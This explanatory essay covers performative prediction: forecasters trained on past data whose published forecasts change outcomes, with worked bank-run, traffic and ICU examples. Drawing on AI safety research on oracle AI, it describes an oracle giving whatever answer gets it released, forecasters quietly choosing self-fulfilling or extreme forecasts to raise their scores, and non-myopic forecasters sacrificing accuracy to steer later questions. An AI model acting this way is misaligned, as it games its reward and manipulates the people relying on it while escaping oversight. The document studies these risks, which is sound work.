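# How forecasters trained on past data behave when their predictions affect outcomes

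## What changes when a forecaster trained on the past begins to influence the future?

A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto that road. When a lender predicts that a borrower will default, it charges more for the loan, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences that perform an act rather than report one, such as "I promise to do this by tomorrow". Economists worried about performative prediction for most of the twentieth century, and machine learning researchers took it up much later. The problem is especially serious in machine learning because models usually learn through historical training, which means fitting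 a model to past cases whose outcomes its predictions could not have influenced. Records of these cases can teach the model a lot about the world, but they contain no information about how the world reacts to its predictions.

### Learning from past cases

Most forecasting models come out of supervised learning. The modeller collects past cases, each of which pairs an input with an outcome. For a bank, the input might be an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the outcome is whether the applicant later defaulted. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into a forecast, here a probability of default. A loss function attaches a penalty to every forecast, small if the forecast was close to what happened and large if it was far off. Training adjusts the parameters to bring down the average penalty over the *n* past cases:

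average loss = (1/*n*) × [loss(forecast 1, outcome 1) + … + loss(forecast *n*, outcome *n*)]

A forecaster's low average error on past cases is useful only if new cases resemble them. The usual theory therefore assumes that past and future cases come from one fixed probability distribution, or in the words of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, from a process "impervious to any model's predictions". This assumption can fail because the world changes independently of the model or because the model changes it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate the difference with a hospital that predicts which discharged patients will soon return. An ageing population changes the hospital's cases whether or not anyone runs the model, whereas a high predicted risk prompts a follow-up visit that may prevent the readmission. Newer data help the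 model account for ageing, but they don't reflect the effect of these follow-up visits if the hospital gathered them before it started using the model.

In causal terms, deploying a model is an intervention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) draws the change as an extra arrow from the forecast to the outcome. In the old records, a loan applicant's circumstances affected the outcome under the bank's earlier practices. After deployment, those circumstances also determine a forecast, which itself affects the outcome. In the loan example that Kehrenberg and colleagues use throughout their survey, the model assigns some applicants a high risk, the bank raises their interest rate, and they then default more often than the model predicted, even if it fitted the old records perfectly.

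Applicants may also change their inputs, for instance by altering their payment habits to get a better prediction. That is a separate effect with a large literature. The question of how a forecaster should treat its influence is clearest when only outcomes respond to the prediction.

### Why honesty pays when a forecast has no influence

When forecasts are probabilities, the standard losses are proper scoring rules with the sign reversed. A scoring rule gives the forecaster a number that depends on the forecast and on what then happened. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* gets the best expected score by reporting *q*, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with two strictly proper rules. For a yes-or-no event and a reported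 probability *p* they are:

- Logarithmic rule: ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.
- Quadratic rule: 2*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] if the event happens, 2(1 − *p*) − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] if it does not.

The logarithmic rule is the more important of the two today. Developers train large language models to predict text using the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed.

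If a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.7 but reports 0.9, the expected score under the logarithmic rule is 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or about −0.765. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Report | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.50 |

An honest report has the highest expected score under both rules. For the quadratic rule, the expected score is *q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)². The forecaster cannot change the first two terms, which depend only on how uncertain the event is, and the last term is a penalty that is zero only when *p* = *q*.

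All this holds because *q* is fixed while the forecaster considers different reports. If the report changes *q*, the first two terms change too, and they are largest when *q* is close to 0 or 1. A forecaster that accounted for its influence could then improve its expected score by making the event more predictable, even if its forecast became less accurate. Changing the scoring rule does not remove this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast would match the probability that results from it, but a different forecast gets a better expected score.

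### The response function

The response function, *f*(*p*), describes how a forecast influences an event. It gives the event's probability after the forecast *p* is published. The baseline probability is the event's probability when nobody publishes a forecast. A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once published, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose that a main road jams on 80 per cent of Friday evenings when there is no forecast, and that when a forecast *p* is published, drivers respond so that the probability of a jam becomes *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*. (The figures are invented.) A model trained on past Fridays without forecasts learns the baseline of 0.8, which is correct for those Fridays. Once it publishes 0.8, some drivers stay away and the probability falls to 0.5. If the service then publishes 0.5, drivers come back and the probability rises to 0.65. The only forecast that is still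 correct after it is published is the fixed point, 0.6, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Publishing a forecast of 0 is different from publishing none, because telling drivers that a jam is impossible draws enough extra traffic to raise the probability from the baseline of 0.8 to *f*(0) = 0.9.

Traffic is the standard example of a self-defeating forecast, where a higher *p* lowers the probability of the event. Bank runs are the standard self-fulfilling example, because depositors who read that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) attributes the difference to two kinds of people. "Hermits" act contrary to what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do. Medicine has both kinds of forecast. The readmission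 model's forecast defeats itself when the follow-up visit prevents the readmission. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a model that predicts death can fulfil its own forecast if doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients it predicts will die.

A self-fulfilling forecast can be inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, ran a simulation in which a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies and investors reacted to the predictions. A company's actual profit was 70 per cent of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast and the network predicts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast raises the profit but is too low. The correct public forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Nobody would arrive at that number from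 records of the company's profits in the absence of forecasts.

A forecast that fails to come true isn't always a bad one. A hospital that monitors patients in intensive care hopes to prevent the harm its alarms predict. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) groups such monitoring with predictive policing and with models that predict which customers are about to leave, because in each case the user acts to reduce the predicted risk. These users need a baseline probability, which is the risk under existing practice, without the new system. It is a mistake to read that baseline as a prediction of what will happen once the system is in use, or to mark the model down because the patients survived.

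### Whether a correct public forecast exists

For a long time, people argued about whether a public forecast of social events could be correct at all. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern thought it could not. He had spent time at Harvard, whose Economic Service sold business forecasts, and in 1928 he published a book attacking the practice. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, with each guess prompting a counter-guess without end (Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He used the same example again in the book on game theory that he later wrote with John von Neumann.

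Two replies came in 1954, one from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and one from Herbert Simon, who independently studied election forecasts that draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both distinguished private forecasts, which nobody acts on, from public ones, and showed that a correct public forecast exists if the response to it is bounded and continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's version with a square that has the forecast *p* along the bottom and the resulting probability *f*(*p*) up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. The response curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct because *f*(*p*) = *p*.

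For events with more than two possible outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous response has at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from publishing it. There can be several, as may happen with bank runs. If any change in the forecast changes the resulting probabilities by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one. A response with a jump may have none. Suppose a health department starts a vaccination campaign whenever the published probability of an outbreak is at least 0.5, and the campaign cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and every forecast of 0.5 or more is too high.

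The 1954 result concerns whether a correct forecast exists. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck read it as a claim that a forecaster who publishes, sees the reaction and adjusts will eventually find one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood the theorem, and a simple case supports them. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* makes the actual probability *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. A forecast of 0.8 produces a probability of 0.2, the adjusted forecast of 0.2 produces 0.8, and the adjustments never settle. Yet a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct from the start, because it produces a probability of 0.5. Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions can therefore occur even when a correct forecast exists.

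It is less clear how much this helps a working forecaster. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. But in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera observes that even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster in the 1954 model may never find it, because doing so requires knowing the entire response, including how far people will believe the forecast. This seems the more serious objection for a model trained on historical data, because those data show what happened at the baseline, and a single baseline probability is compatible with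 any response function.

### The question returns in machine learning

Economic theory absorbed the 1954 argument, but the people who built statistical learning theory continued to assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Two lines of work changed that. One came from research on the safety of advanced AI. An "oracle" is a proposed AI system that can only answer questions, but it can still affect the world because people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, as a worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that seeks reward and has at least one possible answer that would lead its users to release it. Such an oracle would give that answer whether or not it was true. They proposed designs meant to remove this incentive.

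The other line began in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave performative prediction its name and a general mathematical form. They used a "distribution map" instead of a response function for one event. The map assigns to every possible model the distribution of cases that would arise if someone deployed it. This change matters because Morgenstern had in mind one authoritative forecast about one economy, whereas a lending model issues a separate forecast for each applicant and affects each of them separately. The formalism also let researchers study the common practice of repeatedly retraining a model on the data its deployment has produced. Oesterheld and colleagues later brought the two lines together by asking which forecasts a scoring rule rewards when the forecaster knows *f*.

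Perdomo (2025) returns to Morgenstern's question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* and proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that agree, to within a small error, with the outcomes they help to cause, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range. This holds even if outcomes respond discontinuously to the forecast, because the forecaster may randomise. In the vaccination example, it could toss a coin to choose between publishing 0.499 and 0.5. Outbreaks would then occur half the time, and the average forecast would be 0.4995. But outbreaks would occur in nine out of ten cases when the forecast was 0.499 and in one out of ten when it was 0.5. Whether the forecasts agree with outcomes therefore depends on the checks chosen, which Perdomo's definition specifies.

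This kind of agreement can also be nearly useless. If an event always takes on whatever probability the forecaster publishes, forecasts of 0.5 and 1 are both exactly right, but the first leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss and the second makes the event certain. Perdomo constructs a case in which forecasts pass every such check but explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average error is larger than any rival model's would have been if deployed instead.

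Perdomo's algorithm learns by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases observed. Historical records contain no outcomes that followed the model's own forecasts, so a model trained only on those records must publish its first forecast with a way of handling its own influence that has not been tested.

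## Which forecasting policies fit the past equally well, and what does each say once it is published?

A forecasting policy is a rule that turns the probabilities a forecaster has computed into the number it reports. When a forecast can affect its own outcome, several policies are arguably sensible. The forecaster could report the baseline probability, which is the no-influence forecast, or a fixed point. It could also report the score-maximising forecast, which has the best expected score once the forecaster's own effect on the event is counted (the literature on performative prediction calls this "performatively optimal"). These three forecasts are always the same on records of the past, but when the forecast can affect the outcome, they can be 20, 10 and 97 per cent respectively for the same bank on the same day.

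### Why historical records cannot tell the policies apart

Take one case from the training data and call its baseline probability *b*. Nobody acted on a forecast in that case, so the outcome had probability *b* whatever number the model now produces for it. In terms of the response function, *f*(*p*) = *b* for every *p*, and the graph of *f* is a flat line. Each policy then has only one possible answer:

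- The no-influence forecast is *b* by definition.
- The only fixed point is *b*, since *f*(*p*) equals *b* everywhere.
- The score-maximising forecast is the *p* with the best expected score when the event has probability *f*(*p*). That probability is *b* for every *p*, and a strictly proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to the report *p* = *b*.

The policies make the same prediction in every historical case, so they have the same loss on the training data and on any historical records a developer holds back for testing. Collecting more of these records or switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not separate them. The policies differ only where *f* varies with *p*, and the historical training data contains no such cases.

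Most work on scoring rules implicitly assumes that forecasts don't influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites McCarthy (1956) as an exception, because he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event.

A score maximiser fits past data as well as the other policies only if it treats old cases as beyond its influence. If a model applied the response function of a live bank run to a bank from the archives, it might report 97 per cent for a run that had a 20 per cent chance, and training would soon correct it. Historical training therefore rules out some policies, but it can't distinguish a forecaster that would use its influence if it had any from one that never would.

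Machine learning researchers call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Developers often treat such predictors as equivalent. In the first version of the paper (2020), the researchers identified underspecification as a key reason models behave unexpectedly badly in the real world.

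More data of the same kind does not help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* for causal models that agree on everything observed but predict different results from an intervention. In the worst case, any learner's error about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the observations. The learner gets the same data whichever of the two models is true, so it gives the same answer either way, and that answer must be at least half the disagreement away from one of them.

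They also trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the ink colour tracked the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, which broke the link, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases, as often as labels based only on colour disagreed with them. Shape and colour had always gone together in training, just as "what happens" and "what would happen without a forecast" always go together in historical records.

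Someone has to intervene to tell the candidates apart. Khanzadeh and colleagues choose an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, try it on the real system and discard every candidate that the result contradicts. Their method's guarantee holds only if the true system was among the candidates at the start. For a forecaster, the equivalent of an intervention is a case in which people will read the forecast and act on it.

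A forecaster that learned *f* would still need a policy for using it. A language model that had read widely about bank runs, for example, might estimate very well how depositors would respond to its forecast, but it would still have to choose which forecast to give.

### A bank run under each policy

An example from Oesterheld and colleagues makes the differences concrete. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints *p*, the probability of a run becomes

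*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The example does not specify the chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. Suppose this baseline is 20 per cent, an added assumption on which the first two rows of the table depend. Old records of similar banks, for which nobody published forecasts, then show a run in one case out of five. Every policy learns from these records to report 20 per cent, with an expected quadratic score of 0.68 and an expected logarithmic score of −0.50. The other columns show what happens when the newspaper prints the forecast and the forecaster knows *f* exactly.

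| Policy | Report on old records | Printed forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-influence forecast | 20% | 20% | 15.8% | 0.730 | −0.442 |
| Forecast of the world in which "20%" was printed | 20% | 15.8% | 12.9% | 0.773 | −0.389 |
| Lowest fixed point | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| Middle fixed point | 20% | 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
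| Highest fixed point | 20% | 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| Quadratic-score maximiser | 20% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | minus infinity |
| Logarithmic-score maximiser | 20% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | −0.252 |

The no-influence forecaster publishes a 20 per cent chance of a run, which reassures some depositors and lowers the actual chance to 15.8 per cent. The forecast is therefore 4.2 percentage points too high once it is published. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw, because the forecast assumes that nobody reads it and anyone reading it knows that assumption is false. The objection is fair for a depositor deciding whether to withdraw, but it has less force for a regulator who is deciding whether the bank needs help and wants to know how it would fare if left alone. Both want "the probability of a run", but the training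 data do not determine which of these two probabilities the model should give.

The second row shows a design that Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, discuss in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Their forecaster predicts what would happen if a simpler forecaster's prediction were published in place of its own. If the simpler one reports the baseline of 20 per cent, the forecaster reports 15.8 per cent, the chance of a run once 20 is printed. But the newspaper then prints 15.8, which reassures depositors further, and the chance falls to 12.9 per cent. Printing each new figure in turn gives 11.3, then 10.6, and so on towards 10 per cent. On old records this forecaster also reports 20 per cent, because nobody read the simpler forecaster's predictions there either.

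The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, where the last term of *f* is zero. The one at 60 is unstable because, near it, the chance of a run changes by more than the forecast does. A forecaster that published 61 per cent and kept correcting itself would move towards 90, and one that published 59 would move towards 10.

All three fixed points are correct forecasts, so a forecaster restricted to correct forecasts can still choose between a fairly safe bank and one that will probably collapse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this concern about AI systems built only to predict, which would in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Heitzig thinks the danger lies more in this freedom than in the influence itself. People consult forecasters to be influenced by the answer, but their question doesn't determine which correct answer the forecaster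 should pick.

He proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities instead of one. This is the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted some part of it and acted on that part. When *f* is constant, the set shrinks to a single number, the baseline, so this policy fits old records as well as the others do. If the forecaster may report only intervals, and readers' reactions meet a monotonicity condition, the reported interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. For this bank, that would be 10 to 20 per cent. A more inclusive version contains every fixed point, so it would have to include 10, 60 and 90 per cent, which would be of little use to a depositor.

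### Why score maximisers go to extremes

Under the quadratic rule, a correct forecast scores higher when the event's probability is near 0 or 1, and lowest when it is 0.5. Every strictly proper rule has a similar bowl-shaped score curve, though its lowest point need not be at 0.5. Among the fixed points for the bank, 60 per cent scores 0.52, while 10 and 90 per cent both score 0.82, so the quadratic rule gives no reason to prefer the safe bank to the failing one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between two others never has the highest score of the three.

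A maximiser can score higher still by publishing a forecast that is not a fixed point. If it raises its forecast from 90 to 100 per cent, the chance of a run rises from 90 to 94.6 per cent. The part of the score that rewards predictability rises from 0.820 to 0.898. The penalty for overstating the probability by 5.4 points is 2 × 0.054², or about 0.006, which leaves a total score of 0.892. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty if the newspaper prints 100 per cent and no run follows, so a maximiser using that rule stops at about 97 per cent.

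The forecaster can likewise improve its score by moving its report slightly away from almost any fixed point. If it moves the report by ε, the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to ε², but the benefit from making the event more predictable is proportional to ε, so the benefit is larger when ε is small enough. For example, when the bank forecast goes from 90 to 91 per cent, the quadratic score rises by about 0.01, even after a penalty of about 0.00003. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the response function is flat there or the point is at the bottom of the score curve. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these coincidences have probability zero when the response function comes from a smooth and sufficiently varied random distribution.

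They also show that a maximiser may avoid a fixed point even when it is the only one. For example, let *f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.06, whose only fixed point is 0.6. Reporting 60 per cent gives an expected quadratic score of 0.52, while reporting 100 per cent raises the probability to 96 per cent and gives a score of 0.92. The general proof uses the same construction. It starts from a world in which every forecast fulfils itself, so some other forecast must score better than the chosen one. It then weakens the forecast's influence just enough to leave a single fixed point.

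How inaccurate will a maximiser be? Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of a correct forecast *p*, with first and second derivatives *G*′ and *G*″. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives, for any optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*) / *G*″(*p*)

The left side is the error. On the right, *f*′(*p*) measures how strongly the event responds to a small change in the forecast, and the fraction depends only on the scoring rule. The fraction is *p* − 0.5 for the quadratic rule and *p*(1 − *p*) ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] for the logarithmic rule, where its absolute value never exceeds about 0.22.

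If changing the forecast never moves the event's probability by more than *L* times the change, the error is at most *L*/2 under the quadratic rule and about 0.22*L* under the logarithmic rule. For *L* = 0.25, the limits are 12.5 and 5.6 percentage points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with straight-line response functions, the largest errors reached the *L*/2 and 0.22*L* limits for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the largest errors shrank, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely and the forecast cannot go beyond 0 or 1.

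They also simulated events with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that would result if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. For less confident forecasts, they averaged these probabilities, weighted by the forecast. They obtained a result in the allotted time for 948 of 1,000 such response functions. The distance between the score-maximising forecast and the resulting probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. It exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

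Large errors are therefore common in the simulations, even when the response isn't specially contrived. But only the forecast affects the outcome in the simulated world, so it has far more influence than most real forecasts do. The error bounds are small when influence is weak. If *L* is 0.02, for example, the quadratic maximiser can be wrong by at most one percentage point.

A different scoring rule can reduce the error, but it has a drawback. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* showed earlier that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. It also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no events and particular forms of *f*. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for yes-or-no events. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, a strictly proper rule can be chosen to keep the error as small as one likes.

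Such rules have to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A client hiring a human expert might have to stake millions of dollars on accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the reward for accuracy was small, and it would still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

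### Reporting a belief instead of maximising a score

On historical data, a forecaster that reports the probability it has estimated scores the same as one that chooses its reports to maximise its score. Hudson and Treutlein illustrate how the two can differ when forecasts affect outcomes, using an event with two fixed points. Announcing an 80 per cent chance of A makes 80 per cent correct, and announcing 30 per cent makes 30 per cent correct. The maximiser announces 80 per cent because its expected quadratic score is 0.68, against 0.58 for 30 per cent. The truthful forecaster has no reason to prefer either one, so something else must determine which one it announces, such as which number its calculation reaches first.

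Truthful forecasting is difficult when the forecaster's belief depends on its report. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, which can represent two parts of the same system. One sets the report *p* to match the current belief *q*, and the other sets *q* to match *f*(*p*). If they move simultaneously, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the player choosing the report moves first and anticipates the other's response, it chooses the score-maximising forecast.

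In the bank example, two forecasters can use the same scoring rule, know the same response function and still publish different forecasts. Suppose the current forecast of a run is 90 per cent and each considers raising it to 100. The first holds the chance of a run at 90 per cent while comparing the two forecasts. It calculates that its expected quadratic score would fall from 0.82 to 0.80, so it leaves the forecast alone. The second accounts for how the new forecast would change the chance of a run. It calculates that its expected score would rise to 0.892, so it publishes 100.

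Oesterheld and colleagues expect truthful forecasters to be safer, because their reports are informative and no goal determines which fixed point they choose. This seems right about motives, but the choice can still do harm. A truthful forecaster that starts from the baseline and corrects itself ends at 10 per cent, but one that happens to start at 65 per cent ends at 90. A bank run hurts depositors just as much when the forecaster had no preference for one.

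### When no single forecast can be correct

A truthful forecaster may have no accurate forecast to publish, whereas in the bank example it has more than one. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. As in the vaccination example, no forecast is accurate, because any forecast up to 70 per cent is too low and any higher forecast is too high.

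If the records come from a time when such patients did not receive the extra care, every policy learns to report 90 per cent. Once doctors start to act on the forecasts, the policies lead to very different results:

- The no-influence forecaster reports 90 per cent. The patients receive extra care and 20 per cent die.
- A forecaster that describes the world in which doctors saw "90 per cent" reports 20 per cent. The doctors then withhold extra care, and 90 per cent die.
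- A truthful forecaster that looks for a fixed point never finds one. If it keeps correcting itself, it alternates between 90 and 20 per cent. Hudson notes that training by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps, would likewise fluctuate across the threshold.
- The score maximiser reports exactly 70 per cent, the highest number that does not trigger extra care, and 90 per cent die.

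The maximiser forecasts 70 per cent because that is the closest to the truth of the forecasts that leave the death rate at 90 per cent. Its expected quadratic score is 0.74. With a forecast just above the threshold, the death rate drops to 20 per cent, so the forecast is about 50 points too high and the expected score falls to about 0.18. The logarithmic rule also favours 70 per cent. The maximiser does not need to prefer that patients die, since a forecast close to 70 per cent scores better when they do.

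The no-influence forecaster scores much worse after deployment. Its forecast is 70 points too high, and its expected quadratic score is −0.30. But it leads to 20 deaths per hundred patients, compared with 90 under the other model. A hospital that compared the two models only on how well their forecasts matched the outcomes would choose the one that leads to 70 more deaths per hundred patients.

Whatever the doctors see, they either give extra care or they don't, so the only possible death rates are 20 and 90 per cent. Heitzig's rule therefore does give an answer here, because the smallest set that meets his definition contains just those two numbers. This answer is correct, but it doesn't show the doctors which death rate goes with which treatment.

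### Which world the forecast describes, and how the forecaster uses its influence

Hudson and Treutlein separate two properties that are easy to run together. One is the world that the forecast describes. It may be the real world, or a counterfactual one in which the forecast has no influence, for example because nobody sees it. The other is whether the forecaster takes the effects of its report into account when it chooses what to report. They call it consequence-blind if it ignores all such effects and consequence-aware if it does not. (The effects may extend to the forecaster's other predictions as well as the event in question.)

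Hudson and Treutlein argue that describing a counterfactual world does not automatically make a forecaster consequence-blind. They compare such a forecaster to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows that the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Similarly, the newspaper's AI could answer a question about a world in which nobody reads its forecast, but choose the answer for its effect on the real bank. This manipulation would be hard to detect, because once the newspaper prints the forecast, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had gone unread.

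Conversely, a consequence-blind forecaster may describe the real world accurately, including the computer it runs on, without connecting that computer's output to the report it is choosing. To predict the bank run, it has to predict what the computer will print, which means modelling a copy of itself that is modelling another copy, and so on. If this regress ends, it ends at a fixed point, but not one the forecaster selected for its consequences. Substituting a simpler forecaster's output stops the regress and gives the 15.8 per cent in the table.

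The no-influence forecast combines a counterfactual world with consequence-blindness, and Hudson and Treutlein attribute its safety to the consequence-blindness. But "no influence" can be ambiguous when there is more than one forecaster. Suppose two newspapers use separate AIs, each of which assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but takes account of the other's. If one reports 20 per cent, the other predicts the effect of that report and forecasts 15.8 per cent, and the first then revises its forecast to 12.9 per cent. The forecasts can settle only at a fixed point, even though neither AI is searching for one. Imagining that the forecaster does not exist creates a similar problem, because people who want a forecast would probably build another forecaster. Imagining a world in which nobody can build one avoids this, but that world would be so unlike the real one that forecasts about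 it might be of little use.

The word "aware" also has two meanings. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting the effects of one's own outputs from choosing outputs in order to have those effects. A score maximiser does both, while a truthful forecaster that reports a fixed point does only the first. It must predict its effects because the fixed point depends on how people will react.

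Readers may not be able to tell from the published number which kind of forecaster produced it. If the newspaper prints a 10 per cent chance of a run and the forecast proves accurate, its AI may be a truthful forecaster that started from the baseline, or a no-influence forecaster that has been responding to a rival newspaper. It could also be a maximiser that accepts only correct forecasts, which may choose either 10 or 90 per cent because both have the same score.

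## Could the forecaster sacrifice one prediction for the sake of others?

The forecast that a newspaper's AI publishes on Monday can change which questions the editors ask it on Wednesday, or how easy those questions are to answer. In training on historical data, the list of cases is fixed, so a forecast for one case can't change which cases come later or how they turned out. The data therefore don't settle whether the forecaster should optimize each forecast separately or its accuracy over a longer run.

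A myopic forecaster tries only to make its current forecast accurate, while a non-myopic one also takes into account the effects on its other forecasts. Murphy and Kinniment (2022) write in *Steering Behaviour* that a non-myopic language model may sacrifice accuracy on the next word if this improves its predictions over several words overall.

A model can look ahead and still be myopic. A language model choosing between "a" and "an" after "The animal in the cage is" does better if it first works out whether the animal is a tiger or an orangutan. It is still myopic if it does this only to get the article right. A myopic forecaster can also influence the event it is forecasting. In the bank-run example, a myopic score maximiser would still print 97 per cent.

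### When a worse forecast pays

Suppose the newspaper's AI believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a bank made a loss last quarter. The quarter is over, so the forecast cannot change the answer. But if the newspaper prints 80 per cent or more, the regulator freezes withdrawals for a week, which makes a run that week impossible. Otherwise the chance of a run is 50 per cent. The AI's second question is whether there will be a run. (The figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented.)

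If the AI prints 60 per cent, its expected quadratic score is 0.52 on the first question and 0.50 on the second, or 1.02 in total. If it prints 80 per cent, the first score falls to 0.44 but the second rises to 1, for a total of 1.44. A myopic forecaster therefore prints 60, while a forecaster that maximises its total score prints 80. Overstating the first probability by *d* lowers the expected score on that question by 2*d*², and the easier second question adds 0.5, so the sacrifice raises the total whenever *d* is less than 0.5.

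The forecaster may also be able to change how many questions it gets. Hudson and Treutlein describe two simple non-myopic policies. One maximises total accuracy over all the forecasts the model will ever make, and the other minimises total inaccuracy. To see how they differ, let the error of a forecast be 1 minus its quadratic score, so that a perfect forecast has an error of zero. Then

total score = number of questions − total error

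In historical training the number of questions is fixed, so the policy with the highest total score also has the lowest total error. This may no longer hold when forecasts affect the number of questions. An honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of at least 0.5, so each extra question raises the total score. It also raises the total error, unless its answer is certain.

Suppose now that the forecast about the bank's loss affects only what the editors ask next. If the forecast is 80 per cent or more, they ask ten routine questions, each with a 5 per cent chance of a "yes". If it is between 40 and 80 per cent, they ask one question that is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no". If it is 40 per cent or less, they drop the story.

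| First forecast | Later questions | Expected total score | Expected total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One hard question | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 80% | Ten easy questions | 9.49 | 1.51 |
| 40% | None | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The forecaster that maximises its total score forecasts 80 per cent, the one that minimises its total error forecasts 40, and the myopic one forecasts 60. A forecaster that maximises its average score per question would gain nothing from extra questions alone, but it would still favour 80 per cent here because the ten later questions are easy.

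Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best forecast for a single question, but it can change whether a model prefers many questions or few. If 1 is subtracted from every quadratic score, a model that maximises its total score will minimise its total error, so it would prefer fewer questions. A model that maximises its total logarithmic score would also prefer fewer questions, because logarithmic scores are never above zero.

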